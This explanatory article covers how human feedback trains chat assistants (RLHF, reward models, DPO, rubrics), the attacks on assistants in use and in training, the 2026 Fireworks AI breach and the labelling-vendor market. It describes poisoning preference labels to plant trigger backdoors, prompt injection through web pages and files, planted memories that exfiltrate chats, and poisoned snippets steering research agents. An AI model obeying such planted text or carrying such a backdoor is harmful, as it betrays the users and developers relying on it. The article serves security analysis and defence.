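# Security risks of ChatGPT-style assistants and the supply chain of their human-feedback data

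## How human judgements train a chat assistant

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies first train the network on an enormous amount of text, then shape its behaviour with a far smaller set of examples, ratings and tests, much of which people produce. Some of these people are annotators, who are paid to write, compare or grade text and usually work for a contractor rather than the AI company. Others are users who click to rate an answer.

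An attacker can try to mislead a finished assistant while people are using it, or tamper with the human judgements used to train it so that the assistant itself is faulty. Tampering with training judgements is the less familiar attack, and how serious it could be depends largely on where in training a judgement enters and what lies between it and the assistant's answers.

### From raw text to preference labels

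The best-known way to use such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to train a model called InstructGPT. Training recipes have since grown longer and messier, but OpenAI published the figures for InstructGPT, and later systems still use the same components.

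In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights so that it better predicts each next token in a body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models completed an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. A base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3, an assistant that had gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

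Feedback in the later stages of training can change what a model does as well as how it sounds. Lambert disputes the view, common in 2023, that these stages only polish a model's style. Lambert's argument is that base models trained further on mathematics problems learn to reason at length and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before, except that developers normally apply it only to the answers. For InstructGPT, this took about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. Annotators have unusually direct influence at this stage because the model learns to reproduce their words.

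Good answers are slow to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the third stage collects preference labels. Each label records that an annotator judged one answer to a prompt better than another. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so one person could produce 36 labels from a single prompt. The labels covered about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators whose work went into training agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they considered quite high for the task. It probably is, but two annotators, both presumably doing their best, still disagreed more than a quarter of the time. This much honest disagreement makes dishonest labels harder to detect.

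### The reward model

A model produces too many answers during training for people to judge them all, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the annotators' judgements. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for each answer instead of predicting the next token.

The link between scores and verdicts is a formula from statistics called the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores r_chosen and r_rejected, the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen one is

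σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters: adding ten to both changes nothing. Training then minimises, over all the labelled pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

with the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the reward model already ranks the pair as the annotator did, and grows when it does not.

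Suppose the model scores the preferred answer at 1.2 and the other at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.69. The loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator had clicked the other answer, by mistake or on purpose, the model would have given the answer marked "chosen" a probability of only 0.31. The loss would be 1.17, and training would narrow the gap instead. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.31 for the original label and 0.69 for the flipped one, so in this example a label that contradicts what the model has learned has more than twice the effect of one that confirms it.

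When many annotators judge the same pair of answers, one bad label has only a small effect. If three in four prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest when its score is log 3, or about 1.1, higher than the second's. Further flipped labels shrink this gap gradually and reverse the order only once they outnumber the honest ones. But a real reward model rarely sees the same pair many times, and instead generalises from features that many pairs share. Honest labels on similar prompts therefore counteract flipped labels scattered over ordinary prompts, but if the flipped labels all share a feature that appears nowhere else in the data, there are no honest labels with that feature to counteract them.

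Ouyang and colleagues tested how far a reward model reflects particular annotators. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Most of what they learned was evidently common to the annotators, which eases the concern that reward models pick up individual quirks. The result is weaker evidence about sabotage, because these annotators were all following the same instructions in good faith.

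### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage, policy optimisation, the reward model replaces the annotators. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts, here the assistant.) The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the assistant's parameters, or weights, to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, none with human labels. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the assistant had 175 billion.

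What PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

r(prompt, answer) − β · log [π(answer) / π_SFT(answer)].

Here π(answer) is the probability the assistant now gives the answer, π_SFT is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages drift from the fine-tuned model. Without the penalty, the assistant would tend to drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores highly only because its training data contained nothing like them.

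Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that an annotator can neither choose nor label the answers that the assistant generates at this stage. An annotator who tampers with the labels can therefore influence the assistant only through the reward model, and that influence may not reach the assistant. But once the reward model has learned an error, the annotator doesn't need to do anything more for it to persist, and it can affect the score of every answer that resembles the mislabelled ones.

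This procedure lets a modest amount of human work have a large effect on the assistant. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not human values in general. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved assistant's answers and training a new reward model on them, so human labels can enter the training more than once.

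### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is a known result about the penalised objective above. For any reward r, the best possible policy is the starting model reweighted by the reward:

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) · exp(r / β) / Z,

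where π_ref is the starting model and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β · log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + β · log Z. The constant Z is hopelessly expensive to compute, but the pairwise loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. What remains is a loss on the assistant itself:

loss = −log σ( β · log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ).

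In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the assistant in effect serves as its own reward model, and an answer's score is how much more likely it has become since training began. At the first step, every ratio of current to initial probability is 1, so each pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update then makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the rejected answer has the higher score. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, and found that DPO did at least as well as PPO. DPO became common from late 2023, particularly among developers who publish their models.

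Under DPO, a flipped label directly raises the probability of the worse answer, with no separate reward model to dilute the error. There is also no reward model to inspect afterwards, although the implied scores can still be calculated from the assistant and the model it was trained from.

### What now stands beside human comparisons

Developers have since added other sources of judgement. For some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code against tests, and the model is rewarded if the check succeeds. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of them written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, and then about 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released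 in 2025, relied much more heavily on checked problems, but its final training stage still combined them with reward models trained on preferences.

Few requests to an assistant have an answer that a program can check. For the rest, a language model can stand in for the human annotator. This is called AI feedback, and it is much cheaper. Lambert's prices for 2026 are a dollar or more for one human preference label, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, and less than a cent for a model's judgement. An early and influential form is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced for Claude. People write a list of principles, and a model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, which produces examples for fine-tuning. A model also picks the better of two answers according to a principle, which produces preference labels.

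Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but share the biases of the model that made them. Models tend to rate their own answers higher, for example. A dishonest annotator can corrupt only the labels he or she produces, whereas a fault in the judging model or its instructions can affect the whole dataset. Replacing annotators with a model therefore gives attackers fewer ways to tamper with the data, but makes the model a more valuable target.

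A rubric is a written list of criteria, often specific to one prompt, that a model uses to grade each answer. Rubrics fall between a free comparison and an automatic check. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric's hard rules require exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles cover clarity and relevance. Other rubrics give each criterion a weight and subtract points for common mistakes. A model often writes the rubric too, sometimes using an ideal answer as a guide. Anyone who can edit a rubric can change the score of every answer it applies to without changing any labels.

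Developers still use data from people to train their models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's training-data summary for Gemma 4 both list human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists human-generated text alongside synthetic data, and OpenAI attributes part of that model's better behaviour to changes in its grading during reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much weight human comparisons carry in any of these products because, as Lambert notes, the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they train them.

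### The vocabulary of attack

Security specialists distinguish the confidentiality of data, which concerns who can read it, from its integrity, which concerns who can change it. Either can fail without the other. A thief who copies a file of preference labels may learn something useful for a later attack, but the theft does not change the assistant trained on that file. An annotator who deliberately flips labels falsifies the training data, though they may have read nothing beyond their assigned tasks.

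*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses "integrity violation" to mean that an AI system fails at its intended purpose and produces what the attacker wanted. This is different from a violation of data integrity, in which the data is changed. Changed data can cause an assistant to misbehave, but the main difficulty is showing when it does.

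Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. In label flipping, a narrow form of poisoning, the attacker can change only the labels. An annotator who chooses between two answers is in roughly this position. Annotators who also write prompts or whole answers can do more.

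Some poisoning just makes a model worse, while a backdoor plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters at the end of a prompt. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, since otherwise users would set it off by accident and somebody would notice. In Rando and Tramèr's formulation, a backdoored reward model scores the acceptable answer above the harmful one on an ordinary prompt, but reverses that order when the trigger is added to the same prompt. Such a reward model could pass any test that doesn't include the trigger.

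An attacker needs access to the training data to plant a backdoor, and to the model's input to deliver the trigger. The second kind of access is easy to get with a public chat assistant, because anyone can type a prompt.

An attacker can target a model in training or in use. An attack in use works through the input a finished model reads and leaves its weights unchanged. A familiar example is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around an assistant's safety training. An attack in training interferes with the data, labels, code or weights, and any change that survives is present in every copy of the resulting model.

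## Attacks on an assistant in use, and what an attack on its training adds

Attacks on a finished assistant differ mainly in who writes the harmful text. In a jailbreak, the user writes it to get something out of their own conversation. In prompt injection, an outsider writes text that someone else's assistant will read. Other attackers want stored text, either the documents a model was trained on or the chats a company keeps.

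### Jailbreaks

Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a nerve agent. This training makes refusal more likely on prompts like those in the training examples, but a prompt sufficiently unlike them may still get an answer. A jailbreak might present the request as fiction, spread it over several harmless-looking questions or put it in code. The attacker needs only an account and some patience, and gains an answer that the developer meant to withhold. The jailbreak doesn't change the assistant for other users, although a wording that works can spread quickly once somebody posts it.

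Developers now often add classifiers, separate models that read the prompt and the answer and can block either one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In Anthropic's automated test on a 2024 Claude model, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The models and their safeguards have changed since. The rate that matters is how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, which can be much higher than the rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.956^50) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones, and a company can close the account of somebody who keeps trying.

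### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any page it opens as one sequence of tokens. Special markers separate the parts, and training teaches the model to give each part a different authority, but nothing guarantees that it will. A prompt injection attacker exploits this by putting instructions in a web page, shared file, email or code repository that an assistant may read while working for someone else.

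The attacker's gain depends on what the user has allowed the assistant to do. An assistant that can only search the web may give a false answer. One with access to a mailbox could follow instructions in an incoming email and forward private messages. Developers limit the damage by narrowing these permissions and making the assistant ask before it sends, buys or deletes anything.

Planted text can also influence an assistant without containing instructions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied assistants that run many web searches and write a report with citations. In one example, a dozen-word sentence recommending an invented Mexican restaurant was added to the search-result snippet of a Reddit thread, and this was enough for the agent to recommend the restaurant and cite the thread. The sentence is hard to filter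 because it reads like an ordinary tip. It is false evidence rather than an injected instruction, but in both cases the attacker needs a place to write where the assistant will look.

The attacker cannot know what a user will ask or which searches the agent will run. Zhang and colleagues found that this matters less than one would expect, because agents keep returning to the same pages. They define a page's recurrence as the share of related questions for which the agent retrieves it:

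recurrence = (number of related questions for which the agent retrieves the page) / (number of related questions).

In one study, three open research agents were given 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages that ordinary users can write on made up 17–23% of the addresses the agents retrieved, and one agent fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group. An attacker can therefore search a topic, note which of these pages keep coming up, and post a comment on one of them.

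The probability that the report mentions the attacker's product is then

Pr(mention) = Pr(the agent receives the altered text) × Pr(mention, given that it does).

With as few as 13 words added to a single page, the first factor was 57–76%, depending on the topic, and the second was 38–51%. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives a range of roughly 22% to 39% of all reports. When the agent read whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, and the planted text made up at most 4% of a thread, the second factor was still 30–53%. In a harder test with 460 risky questions about medical supplements, altering one page led the agents to recommend a fake compound up to about 10% of the time.

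Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks in a simulation that swapped altered text into search results, without changing the live web. They could not attack OpenAI's or Google's research products this way because those products run their searches on the companies' own servers. They could only count citations, and 12.1% of those in Gemini Deep Research pointed to pages that users can edit. Gemini is therefore exposed to the attack, but they could not measure how often it would succeed. They also tested defences on the open agents. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and simple anomaly detectors did not reliably find either the planted text or the reports it had affected.

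### Planted memories

Many assistants save notes about a user, such as a profession or a preferred language, and insert them into later conversations. An attacker who gets an assistant to follow an injected instruction once may be able to make it save a false note. The attack can then continue even if the page containing the instruction is gone, because the assistant inserts the attacker's note each time the user returns.

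In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on the memory of ChatGPT's Mac application. An untrusted web page caused ChatGPT to store an instruction that made it send the user's later messages to a server Rehberger controlled. OpenAI closed the route by which the messages left the application. This removed the worst consequence, but a page might still be able to plant a memory. Users can delete a false memory in seconds, but only after noticing it, and few people read through their assistant's memories. The attack can't succeed more often than the injection that starts it, so any defence against injection also protects memory.

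### Extracting training data

Language models memorise some of the text they train on, particularly text that appears many times, and an attacker with enough prompts can make a model reproduce fragments of it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about 200 dollars on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word, some with personal contact details. OpenAI then blocked the particular method they had used, but the memorised text remained in the model's weights.

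The attacker needs only ordinary access but usually has little control over which passages the model reproduces. The risk extends to human-feedback data because developers also train on written answers and some users' conversations. A password in one of those conversations could in principle resurface. The chance is presumably small for any single conversation, and a thief who wants chats could get them more reliably by copying them from wherever a company has stored them.

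### The Fireworks AI breach

Such a theft requires a working credential and does not involve the assistant. The chats may be held by a supplier the user has never heard of. A theft of this kind happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) for more than 10,000 customers.

On 6 October, Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the companies' notices. The intruder had reached settings used by customers' evaluation jobs, including API keys and tokens, which programs use to prove they are authorized to access a service. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests sent to a running model and its answers). On 9 November, it said the intruder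 had also reached billing information and, for a limited set of customers, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) also reports a second intrusion, in which criminals attacked a cloud provider hosting Fireworks' research machines on 23 October. The next day they went through that provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program there, which exposed more customer data. Press accounts disagree about when customers lost their datasets and unfinished models. Claims Journal says it was in the first intrusion, while *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) says it was in the second. Fireworks has blamed a financially motivated group but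 has not explained how the group got the first credentials. It described the breaches as part of a wave in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. According to Greig, Google's investigators have seen such bills exceed 100,000 dollars in a day.

In its notice about the theft of driving-licence records, Uber attributed the breach to compromised credentials at a service provider, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, puts the number of people affected at more than 149,000. According to David's summary of Uber's filings, Uber had built a cloud environment for the provider, and on 7 October an intruder used the provider's valid credentials to read the records there. Uber's alerts did not fire,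 perhaps because the access looked like the provider's normal work. The provider told Uber two days later, and Uber cut the connection.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had conversations stolen. It used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to sort chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that the theft affected fewer than 1% of workspaces and that the stolen data included transcripts from Insights. For the vast majority of those workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where. The lack of labels gives some protection, but Cornelißen points out that a chat containing a customer's name or a password is still sensitive. Cornelißen also reports that the thieves got data that some customers had volunteered for training experiments.

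A customer can take days to learn what it has lost, as Notion did. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about a small set of stolen data, which proved to be synthetic test material. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. Fireworks did not warn that real customer data might be involved until 6 November, and it confirmed the final dataset on 8 November. Notion had deleted the originals by then, but the intruder still had copies.

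Fireworks had also promised Notion by contract that it would keep no data. The help page that Cornelißen quotes says Notion learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks' update, as Cornelißen describes it, says only that its inference and certain training services keep nothing by default and were unaffected. Both statements might be true if Notion's jobs ran under other settings. Either way, Notion evidently had no independent means of checking what Fireworks stored.

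Cursor's loss is the most directly relevant to training. The company makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and had given Fireworks a key to a storage area the two used to share data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the attacker obtained that key and copied coding-agent traces, which are records of what an agent read, wrote and did during a session. Most of the traces dated from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train models on the traces. Cursor says the theft exposed the traces of fewer than 0.05% of these users.

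The key was read-only, so the attacker could copy the traces but not change them. But a few traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the outside software services that Cursor's staff used, and from there into archived source code, customer-support messages and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of these additional credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store where Cursor users download add-ons.

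The copy stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the program tried to give the attacker lasting access to the user's computer. On most machines, a necessary step failed because the program lacked administrator rights, but it still sent the attacker details of the machine. Cursor found no tampering with its own application or updates.

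So a theft of training data led, in a few steps, to tampering with software that other people installed. The companies report that datasets and unfinished models were stolen, but none reports that any were altered. It is less clear whether the intruder could have altered them. Running a program on Fireworks' development machines gives an intruder more power than reading a storage area, but how much it allowed depended on permissions that Fireworks has not described. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for some training services, which suggests that the company thought this route needed closing. David cautions that although the three customers each trace their loss to Fireworks, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

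How much a supplier can lose depends on what its customers have given it. Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, held profile and usage information. An intruder stole some of it in November 2025, but OpenAI reported that the theft exposed no chats, passwords or API keys. Braintrust, which helps companies evaluate their AI systems, held keys to its customers' accounts with AI providers. SecurityWeek reported that hackers got into one of Braintrust's cloud accounts in May 2026 and that the company had to ask customers to replace those keys.

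### How an attack on training differs

An attack on training has a different target, the weights, and most of its advantages and drawbacks follow from that.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Whom it reaches | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | His or her own prompt | The attacker's own conversation | A new filter, or more refusal training |
| Prompt injection | Text that the assistant will read | Users whose assistant reads it | Removing the text, or narrowing permissions |
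| Planted memory | One successful injection | Usually one user | Deleting the entry |
| Extraction | A large number of prompts | People whose text the model memorised | Output filters; for certainty, a model trained without the text |
| Theft of chats | A credential at the developer or a supplier | People whose chats the company stored | Nothing recalls the copies |
| Poisoned training | Some of the training data or its labels | Potentially every user of the model | Restoring an earlier model, or retraining |

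The last row needs some qualification because a backdoor does nothing until somebody supplies the trigger. If the attacker types it, the result is much like a jailbreak, which is how Rando and Tramèr expected their backdoor to be used. An attacker could also combine the training attack with prompt injection by putting the trigger in a web page. An assistant that read the page for another person would then show the planted behaviour in that person's conversation.

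A poisoned model can be easier or harder to patch than the table implies. A developer who knows the trigger can block it with an input filter within hours, as with a jailbreak. The weights stay faulty, but the attack stops working through that developer's service. However, the developer probably doesn't know the trigger, because an unused backdoor leaves nothing in the company's logs, whereas a jailbreak leaves both the prompt and the forbidden answer. Even a known trigger is hard to block in an open-weight model, because the developer cannot filter what people type into copies running on their own machines.

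This persistence comes with delay and uncertainty. Someone trying jailbreaks sees each result within seconds and adjusts the next attempt. Someone who tampers with training data may wait months for the model, and may never learn whether the developer used the data, filtered it out or outweighed it with untampered examples. Access is also harder to get, because changing preference labels requires a job as an annotator or a way into the systems that hold them, whereas anyone can post on Reddit. A break-in at a supplier, whether Fireworks or the labelling vendor Mercor, becomes an attack on training only if the intruder can alter the data and someone later trains on it.

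Most criminals seem to have more to gain from attacking an assistant in use than from attacking its training. The Fireworks intruders apparently wanted model access that they could sell, and a backdoor in a future model would have earned them nothing that month. An attack on training suits someone who can wait longer and wants a behaviour that survives the developer's routine fixes and that the developer has no particular reason to look for.

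### When a conversation becomes training data

Developers train on some of their users' conversations, so an attack on an assistant in use can also become an attack on its training. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a file in the project contains a planted instruction to turn off a security check. The agent follows the instruction. This is prompt injection, and it ends when the user closes the session. But the user has agreed to let the company train on the session, and months later its trace, the record of what happened, is in a training dataset. Cursor's stolen traces were records of this general kind, although nothing suggests that any of them contained injected text.

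The effect on training depends on how the developer uses the trace. Supervised fine-tuning normally trains the model only on the assistant's own output, so the model would learn to do what the agent did after reading the planted instruction, not to write such instructions. That is worse, because the example teaches the model to obey text in a file. If annotators instead compare the trace with other answers, the result depends on their judgement. An annotator who notices the disabled check will prefer an answer that ignored the instruction, which trains the model to resist, but one who looks only at whether the bug is gone may reward the agent for obeying.

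A single trace among a million examples would probably make little difference, but Zhang and colleagues' work on recurring pages suggests that one planted comment could leave many traces. If research agents fetch the same few threads for many related questions, the comment could turn up in many separate conversations, all sharing wording that appears nowhere else in the data. As with flipped labels that share a feature, few honest examples would counteract them. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not train any model on the poisoned reports. An attacker would also have no control over which conversations the developer selects. A user's rating of the answer is another input of the same kind, and people can abuse it deliberately.

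To tell whether an attack has reached the model's weights, an investigator can remove the planted file, clear the assistant's memory and start a new conversation. If the behaviour persists in the unchanged model, it is in the weights. Otherwise, the attack was confined to use. This test is more useful than classifying attacks by intent. The person who planted the instruction may have wanted only to fool one agent on one day, and because data poisoning is usually defined as deliberate, the later effect on the model would count as contamination, even though the model would behave the same way in either case.

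A developer can keep a planted instruction out of the training data by excluding sessions in which the agent read a compromised page, but only if it still knows which pages the agent read. The transcripts that Notion lost to thieves lacked the results of tool calls, which contain whatever an agent fetched, and most had no label tying them to a user or workspace. These omissions limited the harm from the theft, but a company training on records stripped in the same way would find it very hard to trace a bad example back to the page it came from.

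## Who supplies the human feedback

In 2022, OpenAI could say fairly precisely who had labelled the data for InstructGPT. It had found about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a labelling vendor. Candidates took a screening test that compared their judgements with those of OpenAI's researchers, and those who passed could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. But to save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each, so it had no second opinion on most labels.

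That team was tiny by today's standards. Developers now buy feedback from vendors that can add thousands of workers to a project at short notice, and those workers often don't know whose model they are training.

### Where the judgements come from

A developer's own staff probably produce few of the labels, but they decide what the rest should contain. In *揭秘Mercor*, a profile of the labelling vendor Mercor, 周 (2026) reports that developers' research teams are usually closely involved in setting training goals, key tests and data standards. Vendors find the labellers, check their qualifications and manage production.

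Some of a vendor's contractors are generalists who write or compare ordinary answers. Surge AI recruits through the platform Data Annotation Tech, which pays around 30 dollars an hour according to *Feeding the machine*, an article on the trade. Others are experts, such as the bilingual specialist in Chinese law that Mercor advertised for at 70 to 80 dollars an hour. Applicants needed an advanced law degree and at least two years of practice in China. An expert's errors are harder to catch because the developer's own staff mostly lack the expert's knowledge. Subcontractors work for a firm that took the job from the vendor, so there is at least one more company between them and the developer.

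A developer can also recruit contributors without a vendor. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, platforms that pay Chinese professionals 100 to 500 yuan (roughly 15 to 75 dollars) per task to show how they would draft legal advice or assess a company's profits.

Public datasets are cheaper still. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated messages for OpenAssistant, a dataset released in 2023, and Anthropic has published comparisons it gathered for its own research. Anyone can check such data for errors before training on it, but an attacker can study it just as easily, and can contribute to it if the project accepts volunteers. The remaining source is ordinary users who rate answers, whom the company neither selects nor pays.

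### The vendors in late 2026

More figures are public for Mercor than for most vendors, partly because some of its financial documents leaked. It began in 2023 as a recruitment business that used AI interviews to match engineers with technology companies. 周 reports that it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chat assistants. About two thirds of its revenue goes to contractors.

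In May 2026, Mercor disclosed that it had more than 30,000 contractors active each week and was paying them a weekly total of over 14 million dollars. That is roughly 470 dollars each, or about six hours at the law specialist's rate, so many of them presumably fit the work around something else. Mercor's chief executive gave a much larger number, a network of more than five million experts, when announcing a funding round that valued the company at 20 billion dollars (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). 周 cautions that the size of the network does not show how many people are working.

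OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all Mercor clients. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, also lists the newer laboratories Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab as clients, and reports that Mercor's annualized monthly revenue had reached 2 billion dollars by June.

Surge AI has grown to a similar size with much less publicity. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at 1.4 billion dollars. Contrary Research's investor profile, *Surge AI*, reports that the company has more than a million labellers and experts and contracts with most of the leading laboratories. An encyclopaedia entry, also titled *Surge AI*, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as customers and gives the company 110 employees in 2025. These figures imply about 9,000 registered workers per employee, so even if only a small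 fraction are active at once, software and other contractors must do most of the supervising.

Scale AI, the best-known of the older vendors, reportedly took in 870 million dollars in 2024 and advertises more than 700,000 workers with degrees. Handshake, which began as a job network for students and graduates, employs about 800 experts full-time, according to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. That is unusual in an industry that relies on short contracts, and salaried experts are probably easier to vet than short-term contractors. Turing draws on a worldwide pool of software engineers. China also has new vendors of its own. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), also from 虎嗅网, describes reported talks in which Alibaba and Tencent would invest in UniPat, a Chinese vendor then less than a year old, at a valuation of 2.5 billion dollars.

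*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market for specialised training data. A developer unhappy with one of them has few alternatives, and a serious fault at one could affect several assistants. The vendors depend just as heavily on the developers. The vendor Mercor could hardly survive losing the trust of its largest clients, so it has a strong commercial reason to protect their data. But the same clients can request several thousand extra workers at once and later cancel the project, which pressures the vendor to recruit quickly.

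### The path of a single label

Suppose a developer's model keeps missing risks in contracts, so the developer orders graded examples from Mercor. The developer's researchers specify what they want, and Mercor turns the specification into a project, sometimes with a code name that hides the client's identity.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a contractor, given the pseudonym Katya, through two such projects. For the first, she had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who wrote sample prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, which other workers then reviewed. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". The project ended within days. The second project involved grading conversations between a chatbot and real users. Its onboarding call began at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she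 was due to sign the contract.

On Mercor's platform, writers produce the work and reviewers check it. According to the company's guide for contractors, *RL Studio (RLS)*, a writer creates or claims a task, which usually contains a prompt, any files and a rubric, and then submits it. A reviewer approves the task or sends it back with edits. After approval, the platform may restrict further changes. The finished work then goes to the developer, which can filter it before adding it to a training set.

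The guide covers only writers and reviewers. For the other steps, the table shows the access that each job would seem to require.

| Step | Who can read the material | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's instructions | The developer's staff and the vendor's project managers; annotators see a version of them | The developer's staff, and whoever rewrites the instructions for annotators |
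| The vendor's platform | The vendor's administrators | Administrators, or anyone using their credentials |
| The annotator's work | The annotator, and anyone who can see screenshots from the time-tracking software | The annotator, until approval |
| Review | The reviewer | The reviewer, by asking for edits or by approving or rejecting the work |
| Delivery | People with access to the shared storage | People with permission to write to it |
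| The training set | The developer's data and training teams | The same teams, including whoever maintains the filtering code |

A dishonest reviewer may be more dangerous than a dishonest annotator, because one reviewer handles the work of many people. The reviewer could bias the dataset without falsifying anything. For example, if annotators honestly disagreed about whether an assistant should give a certain kind of advice, the reviewer could approve only the labels on one side. Each approved label would still be someone's sincere judgement, so an investigator couldn't detect the bias by checking labels individually and would need to see the rejected work as well.

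When a model grades answers using an expert's rubric, fewer people see each answer. Mercor has reported 89% agreement between AI and human graders on one of its test suites.

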